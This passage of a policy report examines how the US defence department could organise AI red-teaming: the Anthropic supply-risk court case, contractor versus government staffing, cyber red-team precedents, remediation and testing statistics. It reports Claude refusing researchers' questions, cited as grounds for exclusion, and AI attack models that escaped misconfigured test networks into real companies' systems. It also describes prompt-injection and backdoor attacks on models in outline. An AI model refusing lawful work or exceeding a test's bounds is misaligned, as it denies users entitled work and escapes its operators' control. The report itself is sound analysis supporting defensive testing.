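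The department mainly argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an active operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington found that concern reasonable and upheld the designation under the broader statute, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority concluded that a refused contract term, not the company's public advocacy, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

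The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also counted Anthropic's past refusals against it, although the company had later resolved them.

The case was still open in November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that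 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Meanwhile the department turned to other suppliers. In May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) described its deal similarly and said its AI strategy was built around openness, interoperability and choice. In August, an unnamed official told Vincent that the department was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

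### What a red team should take from the dispute

Employing the red team directly would not have protected its access, because government testers, like contractors, would have been studying a model that the department had decided to stop using. Access depends on what the department buys, such as a copy of the model on government computers, the right to test it with its safeguards on and off, and notice of every update. A contract to deploy a model doesn't automatically include these things, and with eight suppliers, the terms could differ in each contract.

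President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, addresses part of the problem. According to Barbee-Garrett and colleagues, it calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on. These clauses would help testers, because their findings would remain true for longer if the vendor could not quietly change the model. But they would not give testers the right to look inside it.

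A red team could also have produced better evidence for the dispute itself. To measure how often a model refuses lawful orders, testers would write several thousand realistic requests, have lawyers confirm that each one was lawful, and count the refusals. If the model refused one request in 200 and an analyst made 50 a day, she would meet a refusal about every four days. A commander could decide whether that was tolerable and whether another model did better. Both sides would learn how often the limits on military use mattered in practice, though who should set those limits would remain a political question.

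The dispute may make some sellers hesitate to show testers where their models refuse, because they have seen the government use refusals as grounds for exclusion. But a seller with seven rivals on the same networks also has reason to be helpful. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the seller's revenue comes from the department.

### What contractors do better

Companies employ many of the scarce specialists, and they can also supply a large team for a short time. Suppose eight new models arrive together and each needs four specialists for two months. A standing team of eight, assessing two models at a time, would take eight months. To finish in two months, the department would need 32 specialists, most of whom would have little to do afterwards. It makes more sense to bring in the extra 24 from contractors for two months.

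The engineers who built a model also know how they trained it, what filters surround it and how it has failed before. Without their help, a red team could spend weeks rediscovering a weakness that the company had already recorded. The department also expects the companies to take some responsibility. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that they must be "careful and thoughtful" about how others could turn their models into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The maker should explain the model, but somebody else should choose and run the attacks used to judge it.

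The department's existing cyber red teams are a poor precedent for either side, because it is unclear how far they rely on contractors. *Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering* (2017) blamed the department's shortfalls on the ad hoc way it had set up these teams, while many senior officials blamed a lack of resources. If the paper was right, an AI red team could have plenty of good people, from the government or from companies, and still do badly because nobody had organised its work.

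### Tests that reached real companies

Outsourced tests can also go wrong while they are running. In 2026, AI models that were supposed to attack practice targets reached the systems of real companies because people had set up the tests incorrectly. The contractor Irregular ran some of those tests.

The main lesson for a military customer is that authorising an attack should involve approving a target and a date and also having someone on the government's side check that the test network is closed. The department could require a second team, independent of the contractor, to try to reach outside systems from the test network before any model runs on it. It could also require live monitoring and give a government employee the means to stop the test at once.

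The incidents support closer supervision of whoever runs the test, but they do not show that the government would have done better. No government team ran the same tests under its own control, so there is no basis for comparison, and civil servants can misconfigure a network as easily as contractors can.

### How much staff direction requires

Both the law and the practical arguments support having officials choose the targets, authorise the attacks, accept or reject the risk and order the repairs. There is little reason to prefer government employees for building tools. Either government employees or contractors could carry out the attacks. The case for using government employees is strongest where the work draws on sensitive intelligence about an enemy, involves a weapon in service, or has to continue in a war zone. It is weak for testing a commercial chatbot that handles travel forms.

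The case for government direction is strong and the case for government staffing is narrower, but directing contractors also takes some staff. Suppose companies carry out ten assessments a year. The department wants its own specialists to reproduce the three most serious findings from each, which takes a week per finding, and wants two specialists present during each two-week attack. That comes to 30 person-weeks of checking and 40 of supervision a year, or about two full-time specialists. If the department did all ten assessments itself, with four specialists working for two months on each, it would need about seven.

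Two is probably too few, because people who only check other people's attacks gradually lose the ability to tell whether an attack was thorough. They need to attack systems themselves, perhaps two or three a year, starting with those too sensitive to give to a company. DeHenre wants the department to lead, task and staff the team. It should therefore lead and task all the team's work, but it needs to staff only a core that is good enough to catch a contractor's mistakes.

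## One central team or many, and whether weaknesses get fixed

The department could keep its government red-teamers in one unit, as DeHenre wanted, or spread them among the services. The nearest precedent is its cyber red teams, which break into the department's own networks as enemy hackers would. These teams have found many weaknesses, but the units they attacked have not always fixed them.

### What a single team gains and loses

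Pooling staff in a central team usually shortens the total wait for assessments, although people often object that it would create a queue. Suppose the Air Force and the Navy each have a team that can do two assessments a quarter. If the Air Force has four systems ready in January and the Navy has none, the Air Force's team needs six months while the Navy's has nothing to do. Together they would finish in three. But the services lose control over who goes first. If the Navy has an urgent system in February, it no longer has an idle team of its own and has to persuade someone in the Pentagon to move that system up the list.

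A central team would also know less about each mission than a service's own team. It might spend its first week learning what a submarine's sonar operator does when the software disagrees with what she hears, which a Navy team would already know. Borrowing operators can help, but someone first has to know which ones to ask for.

On the other hand, separate teams tend to measure different things. Suppose a vehicle appears in 100 frames of drone video and the detector misses it in 60. A team that counts frames reports a 60% failure rate, while a team that counts vehicles reports no failure, because the detector saw the vehicle in the other 40. If two services tested their detectors in these different ways, a commander could not tell from their reports which detector was weaker.

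Independence is also a reason to prefer a central team, though a less clear one. An officer on an Air Force red team may owe her next promotion to people who want the aircraft she is testing. A service can reduce this pressure by putting its red team in its test organisation instead of the program office, but the service's leaders will still want their weapons approved.

The strongest reason to have several teams is that any one team can miss a weakness. If each team has a 30% chance of missing a certain weakness, two teams working independently would both miss it only 9% of the time. Teams with the same training and tools are not fully independent, so sharing methods reduces this benefit.

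A central office can also weaken. The Responsible AI Division of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office is a small central unit with duties across the whole department, though it is not a red team. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reports an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The council through which the division worked with the rest of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

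The services did want central help. Six of the ten organisations GAO surveyed said that sharing resources and good practices would make it easier to apply the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials from four organisations said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the council's absence.

### A small centre with teams in the services

As a middle course, a small central body would write the methods, build shared tools, train people and certify teams. The services would own the teams and carry out most of the attacks.

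The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has already built part of such a centre. Its 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, describe JATIC, a set of standalone software libraries that testers elsewhere in the department can use on their own models. One tool is a collection of known attacks and defences. The office focused on testing models rather than whole systems, partly because the same tools would then work for many missions. It began with models that classify images or detect objects. It had surveyed AI programs and found that they were spending money on their own test resources but still wanted department-wide support.

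The office aimed to let testers without machine-learning expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". That is sensible for measuring accuracy but less reassuring for red-teaming, since an enemy will look for whatever the standard tools leave out. The services would still need some people who can invent attacks.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a more centralised version. The CDAO would keep a shared repository of test results so that officials could compare models and track each one over time. The CDAO's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would do the red-teaming. The repository would solve the problem of incompatible measurements, but the Cell is a more doubtful choice. Its job is to get AI into use quickly, so it has the same reason as a program office to want a mild report.

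### How the department certifies its cyber red teams

Cyber red teams already follow the middle course. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams*, an instruction that took effect in January 2024, the services and defence agencies own and fund the teams and decide whom they report to. To certify a team, the NSA evaluates how well it imitates enemy hackers and whether it can do so with minimal risk to the department's networks, then makes a recommendation to US Cyber Command. If Cyber Command accredits the team, its members can operate across the boundaries between those networks, provided the responsible officials authorise each event.

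A certified team must be able to do three jobs unless the department's chief information officer grants a waiver:

- test a system that the department is still buying, sometimes with the owner's full cooperation
- attack a live network when only a few trusted people know about it
- play the enemy in a military exercise

Certification depends on what a team can do, and its members may be service members, civil servants or contractors. The NSA reviews the standards at least once a year. Cyber Command arranges for teams to share tools and information. The chief information officer collects requests that no team could meet, and officials can use these requests when they plan the budget.

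An AI version could use the same division of labour, but it would need a new examination. The examiners might give a candidate team a detector with a backdoor, a language model with an unreliable filter, and a third model in which they had found no serious flaws after attacking it at length. They would score the team on the flaws it found and on any false alarms it raised about the third model. DARPA's SABER manager observed in 2025 that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, so somebody would have to write this examination almost from scratch.

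### Whether units fixed what the teams found

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) arranges many of the cyber red teams' attacks, usually during major exercises. In 2019 DOT&E called its approach "find-fix-verify". Its assessors told the owners of a network exactly how the attackers had got in, offered a "Green Team" to help develop fixes, and later checked that the same attack no longer worked.

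This seems to have helped. DOT&E reported in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, its account of fiscal year 2023, that commands "almost always" did better in later assessments. At several commands, defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its objectives. But DOT&E was judging its own programme and had no comparable group of unassessed commands.

Auditors' findings were less encouraging when they followed up particular weaknesses. In March 2020, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) published an audit of what units had done about vulnerabilities that red teams had reported. It recommended that the head of US Southern Command rank every unrepaired vulnerability by risk and act immediately on the serious ones. Any that the command could not repair at once should go into a plan with dates it had approved. These recommendations imply that the command was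 not already doing all of this.

The inspector general also recommended that the Secretary of Defense put someone in charge of three jobs: working out how many red teams the department needed and how large they should be, setting training standards, and developing a basic set of tools. These three recommendations, and the one to Southern Command, were still open in June 2026, more than six years later. "Open" means that the auditors have not accepted the work as finished, though the department may have done some of it. Officials wrote the 2024 instruction partly to close gaps the audit had identified.

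DOT&E and the auditors could both be right. A command can improve its defences overall and still leave an old server exposed because no one is responsible for it. The overall improvement offers little protection if an enemy finds that server.

### Too much work, too few people

DOT&E has long complained about a shortage of red-teamers. In fiscal year 2014, it warned that demand for people who could play a cyber enemy was beginning to exceed supply. Three years later, its *Cybersecurity* reported a "continuing shortfall" of certified teams. Many red-teamers with the highest qualification left for commercial jobs in fiscal year 2018, according to *The Pentagon's red team hackers need more time, personnel and money* (Pomerleau, 2019). By 2023, DOT&E expected that replacing the experienced operators lost over the previous several years would take many years.

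The shortage limited what the tests could show. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, covering fiscal year 2022, described a "large gap" between what advanced attackers could do and what red teams could imitate. The teams had too few tools and too little time on the network, and exercise rules seldom let them cause the damage a real enemy would. DOT&E tried to fix the lack of time with longer operations, in which a team quietly explores a network before an exercise and hands its access to the team playing the attacker when the exercise begins.

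DOT&E's proposed remedies for the shortage included much higher pay, faster hiring, more work from home and investment in automated testing. The 2017 SANS paper, *Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering*, blamed poor organisation instead. It recommended designing all the teams together as one complex system, as engineers would design an aircraft, starting with what the system has to do.

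The open audit recommendations support the SANS paper. The department can't know how much money would be enough until it works out how many teams it needs. But good design would not stop a private company from doubling an operator's salary, and DOT&E had seen people leave for that reason. An AI unit that neglected either design or pay would probably repeat the cyber teams' experience.

A separate AI unit might also compete with the cyber red teams for people. DOT&E began preparing to assess AI in fiscal year 2022, and a year later it was identifying the tools a red team would need and setting up a persistent test range. It was also working with the CDAO to obtain models for the cyber red teams to practise on. If those teams take on AI as well, their existing customers will wait longer. If the department creates a separate unit instead, some of its best recruits will probably come from the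 cyber teams.

### The cuts at the test office

DOT&E is the closest thing the department has to a central, independent tester of weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included the failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. It reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. DARPA hoped that DOT&E, among other organisations, would take over SABER's methods.

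On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He estimated in the memorandum that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

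Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported another explanation from unnamed sources, who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defence project, had helped to trigger the decision. If they were right, the testers lost staff partly because they meant to do their job, but readers cannot tell who the sources are.

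In June 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts, warning that they would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the testing office had also lost permission to hire the contractors who filled gaps in its expertise.

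A year later, auditors confirmed some of these fears. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff who oversee individual weapons reported taking on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought troops had become more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. When work on a support contract stopped, the office had trouble getting test data for about two months. It also lost some of the secure rooms where staff could work on classified programs.

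The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO found that several factors had contributed. The civilian posts in GAO's staffing table fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then partly recovered to 45 by the following January. The Cyber Assessment Program, which arranges the red-team attacks, went from ten posts to five and then up to nine. The department therefore kept most of its posts for organising cyber attacks but a much smaller share of those for overseeing the weapons themselves.

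Congress pushed back with limited success. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Lawmakers also gave the office 60 days to explain how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

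By the end of July, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded their return in an August letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They said civilian posts had been cut from 126 to 30, also citing GAO, so the starting figure is uncertain. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the dispute at the end of the month.

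DeHenre's unit would be easier to cut than DOT&E was, unless Congress protected it. DOT&E had four decades of history, a basis in law and a direct line to Congress, and one memorandum still removed about two-thirds of its civilian posts. Teams in several services would be somewhat safer, since a secretary would have to cut each of them, but a determined secretary could still do so.

### How far five teams would stretch

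AI models could take up most of a central unit's schedule. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the unit has five teams and each assessment takes one team six weeks. Working without breaks, the teams have 260 team-weeks a year, enough for about 43 assessments. If eight suppliers each release four new models a year and the unit assesses them all, that takes 32 assessments, leaving 11 for all the armed forces' drones, sensors and command systems.

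Even 11 is optimistic. If leave, training and equipment repairs take ten weeks a year from each team, 210 team-weeks remain, enough for only three systems besides the models. Six weeks is also longer than the 30 days in which the department wants vendors to be able to deploy a new model.

The table keeps the generous assumption of no breaks and changes how the unit handles the 32 models.

| Policy for the 32 models | Team-weeks used | Team-weeks left | Other systems assessed |
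|---|---|---|---|
| Assess each one fully | 192 | 68 | 11 |
| Assess each one fully, with a two-week retest after repairs | 256 | 4 | 0 |
| Let software run routine attacks, with two weeks of human work on each model | 64 | 196 | 32 |
| Assess one model per supplier fully and check the other three for a week each | 72 | 188 | 31 |

Retesting alone would take up all of the unit's time, so a unit that planned only for finding weaknesses could not check whether anyone had fixed them. Automation almost triples the number of other systems the unit can assess, and AI attackers could help even more with testing language models. They would help much less with testing painted vehicles, because flights and weather take up most of the time.

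Selecting models by risk saves about as much as automation, but only if the unit judges the risk well. It would consider how much a model had changed, whether an enemy could write the material it reads, and what it could do without a person's approval. A model that helps to choose targets would therefore be assessed before one that drafts travel claims. The unit should also fully assess a few randomly chosen models that it rated low-risk. If it keeps finding serious weaknesses in them, its selection method is wrong.

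There is a good case for using both a central team and service teams. The same commercial model may serve every branch of the armed forces, so a central team should test it once and share the result. Service teams could then examine how each headquarters has connected the model to files, sensors and people.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team tests a language model with 300 hidden instructions chosen at random from a large collection of attacks, and the model obeys none of them. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 300 independent trials only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

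If every trial is clean, testers can estimate a rough upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 clean trials. Software can run that many text attacks overnight, but flying a drone past a painted lorry 3,000 times is impractical.

The result applies only to attacks drawn at random from that collection, and an enemy chooses his attack. Suppose one wording in 10,000 would fool the model. There is about a 97% chance that none of the testers' 300 random wordings would work. An enemy who tried 30,000 wordings on a public version of the model would have about a 95% chance of finding one that did. If that wording also worked on the military version, he could put it in every document he planted. The model would then fail almost every time against him, even though it failed on only 0.01% of random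 attacks.

When a skilled team searches for the best attack and finds none that works, the result is more valuable, but it doesn't provide such a percentage. In fiscal year 2022, red teams could not break into or move around the networks of at least two commands, even with some initial access. DOT&E credited the commands' staff with hardening the networks. It also believed that the teams fell well short of an advanced enemy, so the result showed only that the networks could hold off those teams under those rules.

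When a red team finds no weaknesses, its report should therefore state how many people attacked the system, for how long, with what access and by which methods. A statement such as "Two specialists with no access to the weights found nothing in a week" is useful to a commander, while "The system passed" is likely to mislead her.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a server

The comparison with cyber red teams is weakest for repairs. If a team breaks into a server through a known software flaw, an administrator can often install the vendor's update, and the team can try again the next day. Many software flaws have a complete fix, though some flaws in old weapons have no such update.

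A weakness in a model may not be fixable. Adversarial training makes known attacks succeed less often but does not stop them all, and new attacks have beaten many published defences.

Fixing a model can also invalidate earlier test results. An update to one program usually leaves most results for other programs valid, but retraining can change weights throughout a model. A detector retrained to resist a roof pattern may become worse at finding lorries in snow, so the red team has to repeat earlier tests.

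The last step of "find-fix-verify" therefore has to change so that the team records how much danger remains instead of marking a weakness as closed. For example, a pattern might have hidden 40% of vehicles from the detector before retraining and 8% afterwards. If the crew notices half of the vehicles the detector still misses, the enemy can expect to hide about 4%. An officer then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for the mission. If it is not, she could allow the drone to fly only alongside a radar aircraft, or forbid crews to report an area clear based on the detector alone.

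### The powers that turn findings into fixes

The cyber instruction has useful rules for getting weaknesses fixed. The red team must report to the organisation that requested the test as soon as it finishes testing. That organisation must write a plan for how and when it will correct the weaknesses found, and send its reports to the department's chief information security officer, who checks the repairs. Cyber Command and the headquarters that runs the department's networks are supposed to set up a process to track fixes "until resolved".

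The weak point is that the organisation with the problem sets its own deadlines. The Department of Defense tells each organisation to rank vulnerabilities by risk and fund fixes for the worst, but it sets no fixed time limit. An AI red team would need deadlines that depend on how dangerous each weakness is. Since retraining may take months, the first deadline should be for making the system safer to use. For example, a program office might have three days to warn crews about a roof pattern, a month to add a check by a second sensor, and six months to retrain the detector.

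Retests need a protected budget. Otherwise a busy unit will put them off to test new systems, whose program managers are asking for help. Any major retraining should trigger another retest. A different team could do some of these retests, which is easier when there are several certified teams.

The red team should also report to someone above the program office. In the cyber system, a security officer in each service or agency reports findings and repairs to Cyber Command and other senior officials. The program that a House subcommittee proposed for AI vulnerabilities could keep a similar record of findings and repairs. Rank also matters. Before the cuts, DOT&E's civilian deputies were senior executives, which had put the office on "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs, according to GAO findings quoted by Warren and Norcross. When those posts disappeared, the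 office lost some of its influence as well as its staff. Congress could tell whether a repair system worked if it received a regular count of overdue fixes, and the total could be made public without revealing how to attack anything.

Red teams also need a right of access. In 2022, the department's contracts with commercial cloud companies did not let it independently test the companies' own infrastructure, although it was moving secret data there. A year later, DOT&E reported that newer contracts and recent legislation required such tests, but limited access had still prevented them. A contract for an AI model would therefore need to set a date for the first test and a penalty for refusing it.

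Authority to delay fielding is the strongest power and the hardest to assign. The law on operational testing gives testers some control over the timing of major weapons programs, but a program can complete a test without passing it. The cyber instruction allows an organisation to accept a vulnerability instead of repairing it. Accepting one is sometimes right, because fielding a flawed drone may still save more lives than fielding none.

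A red team with an absolute veto could also do harm by being too cautious. Its members would be blamed for an attack they failed to predict, but seldom for lives lost while a useful system was delayed. A better rule would delay fielding by default when a program misses the deadline for fixing a serious weakness. The program could proceed if its repair passed a retest, or if a senior official outside the program office accepted the risk in writing. That official should consult the commander whose troops will use the system, and the acceptance should expire after a few months. The program office would then have to seek permission to field an unrepaired system, instead of the red team having to plead for a repair.
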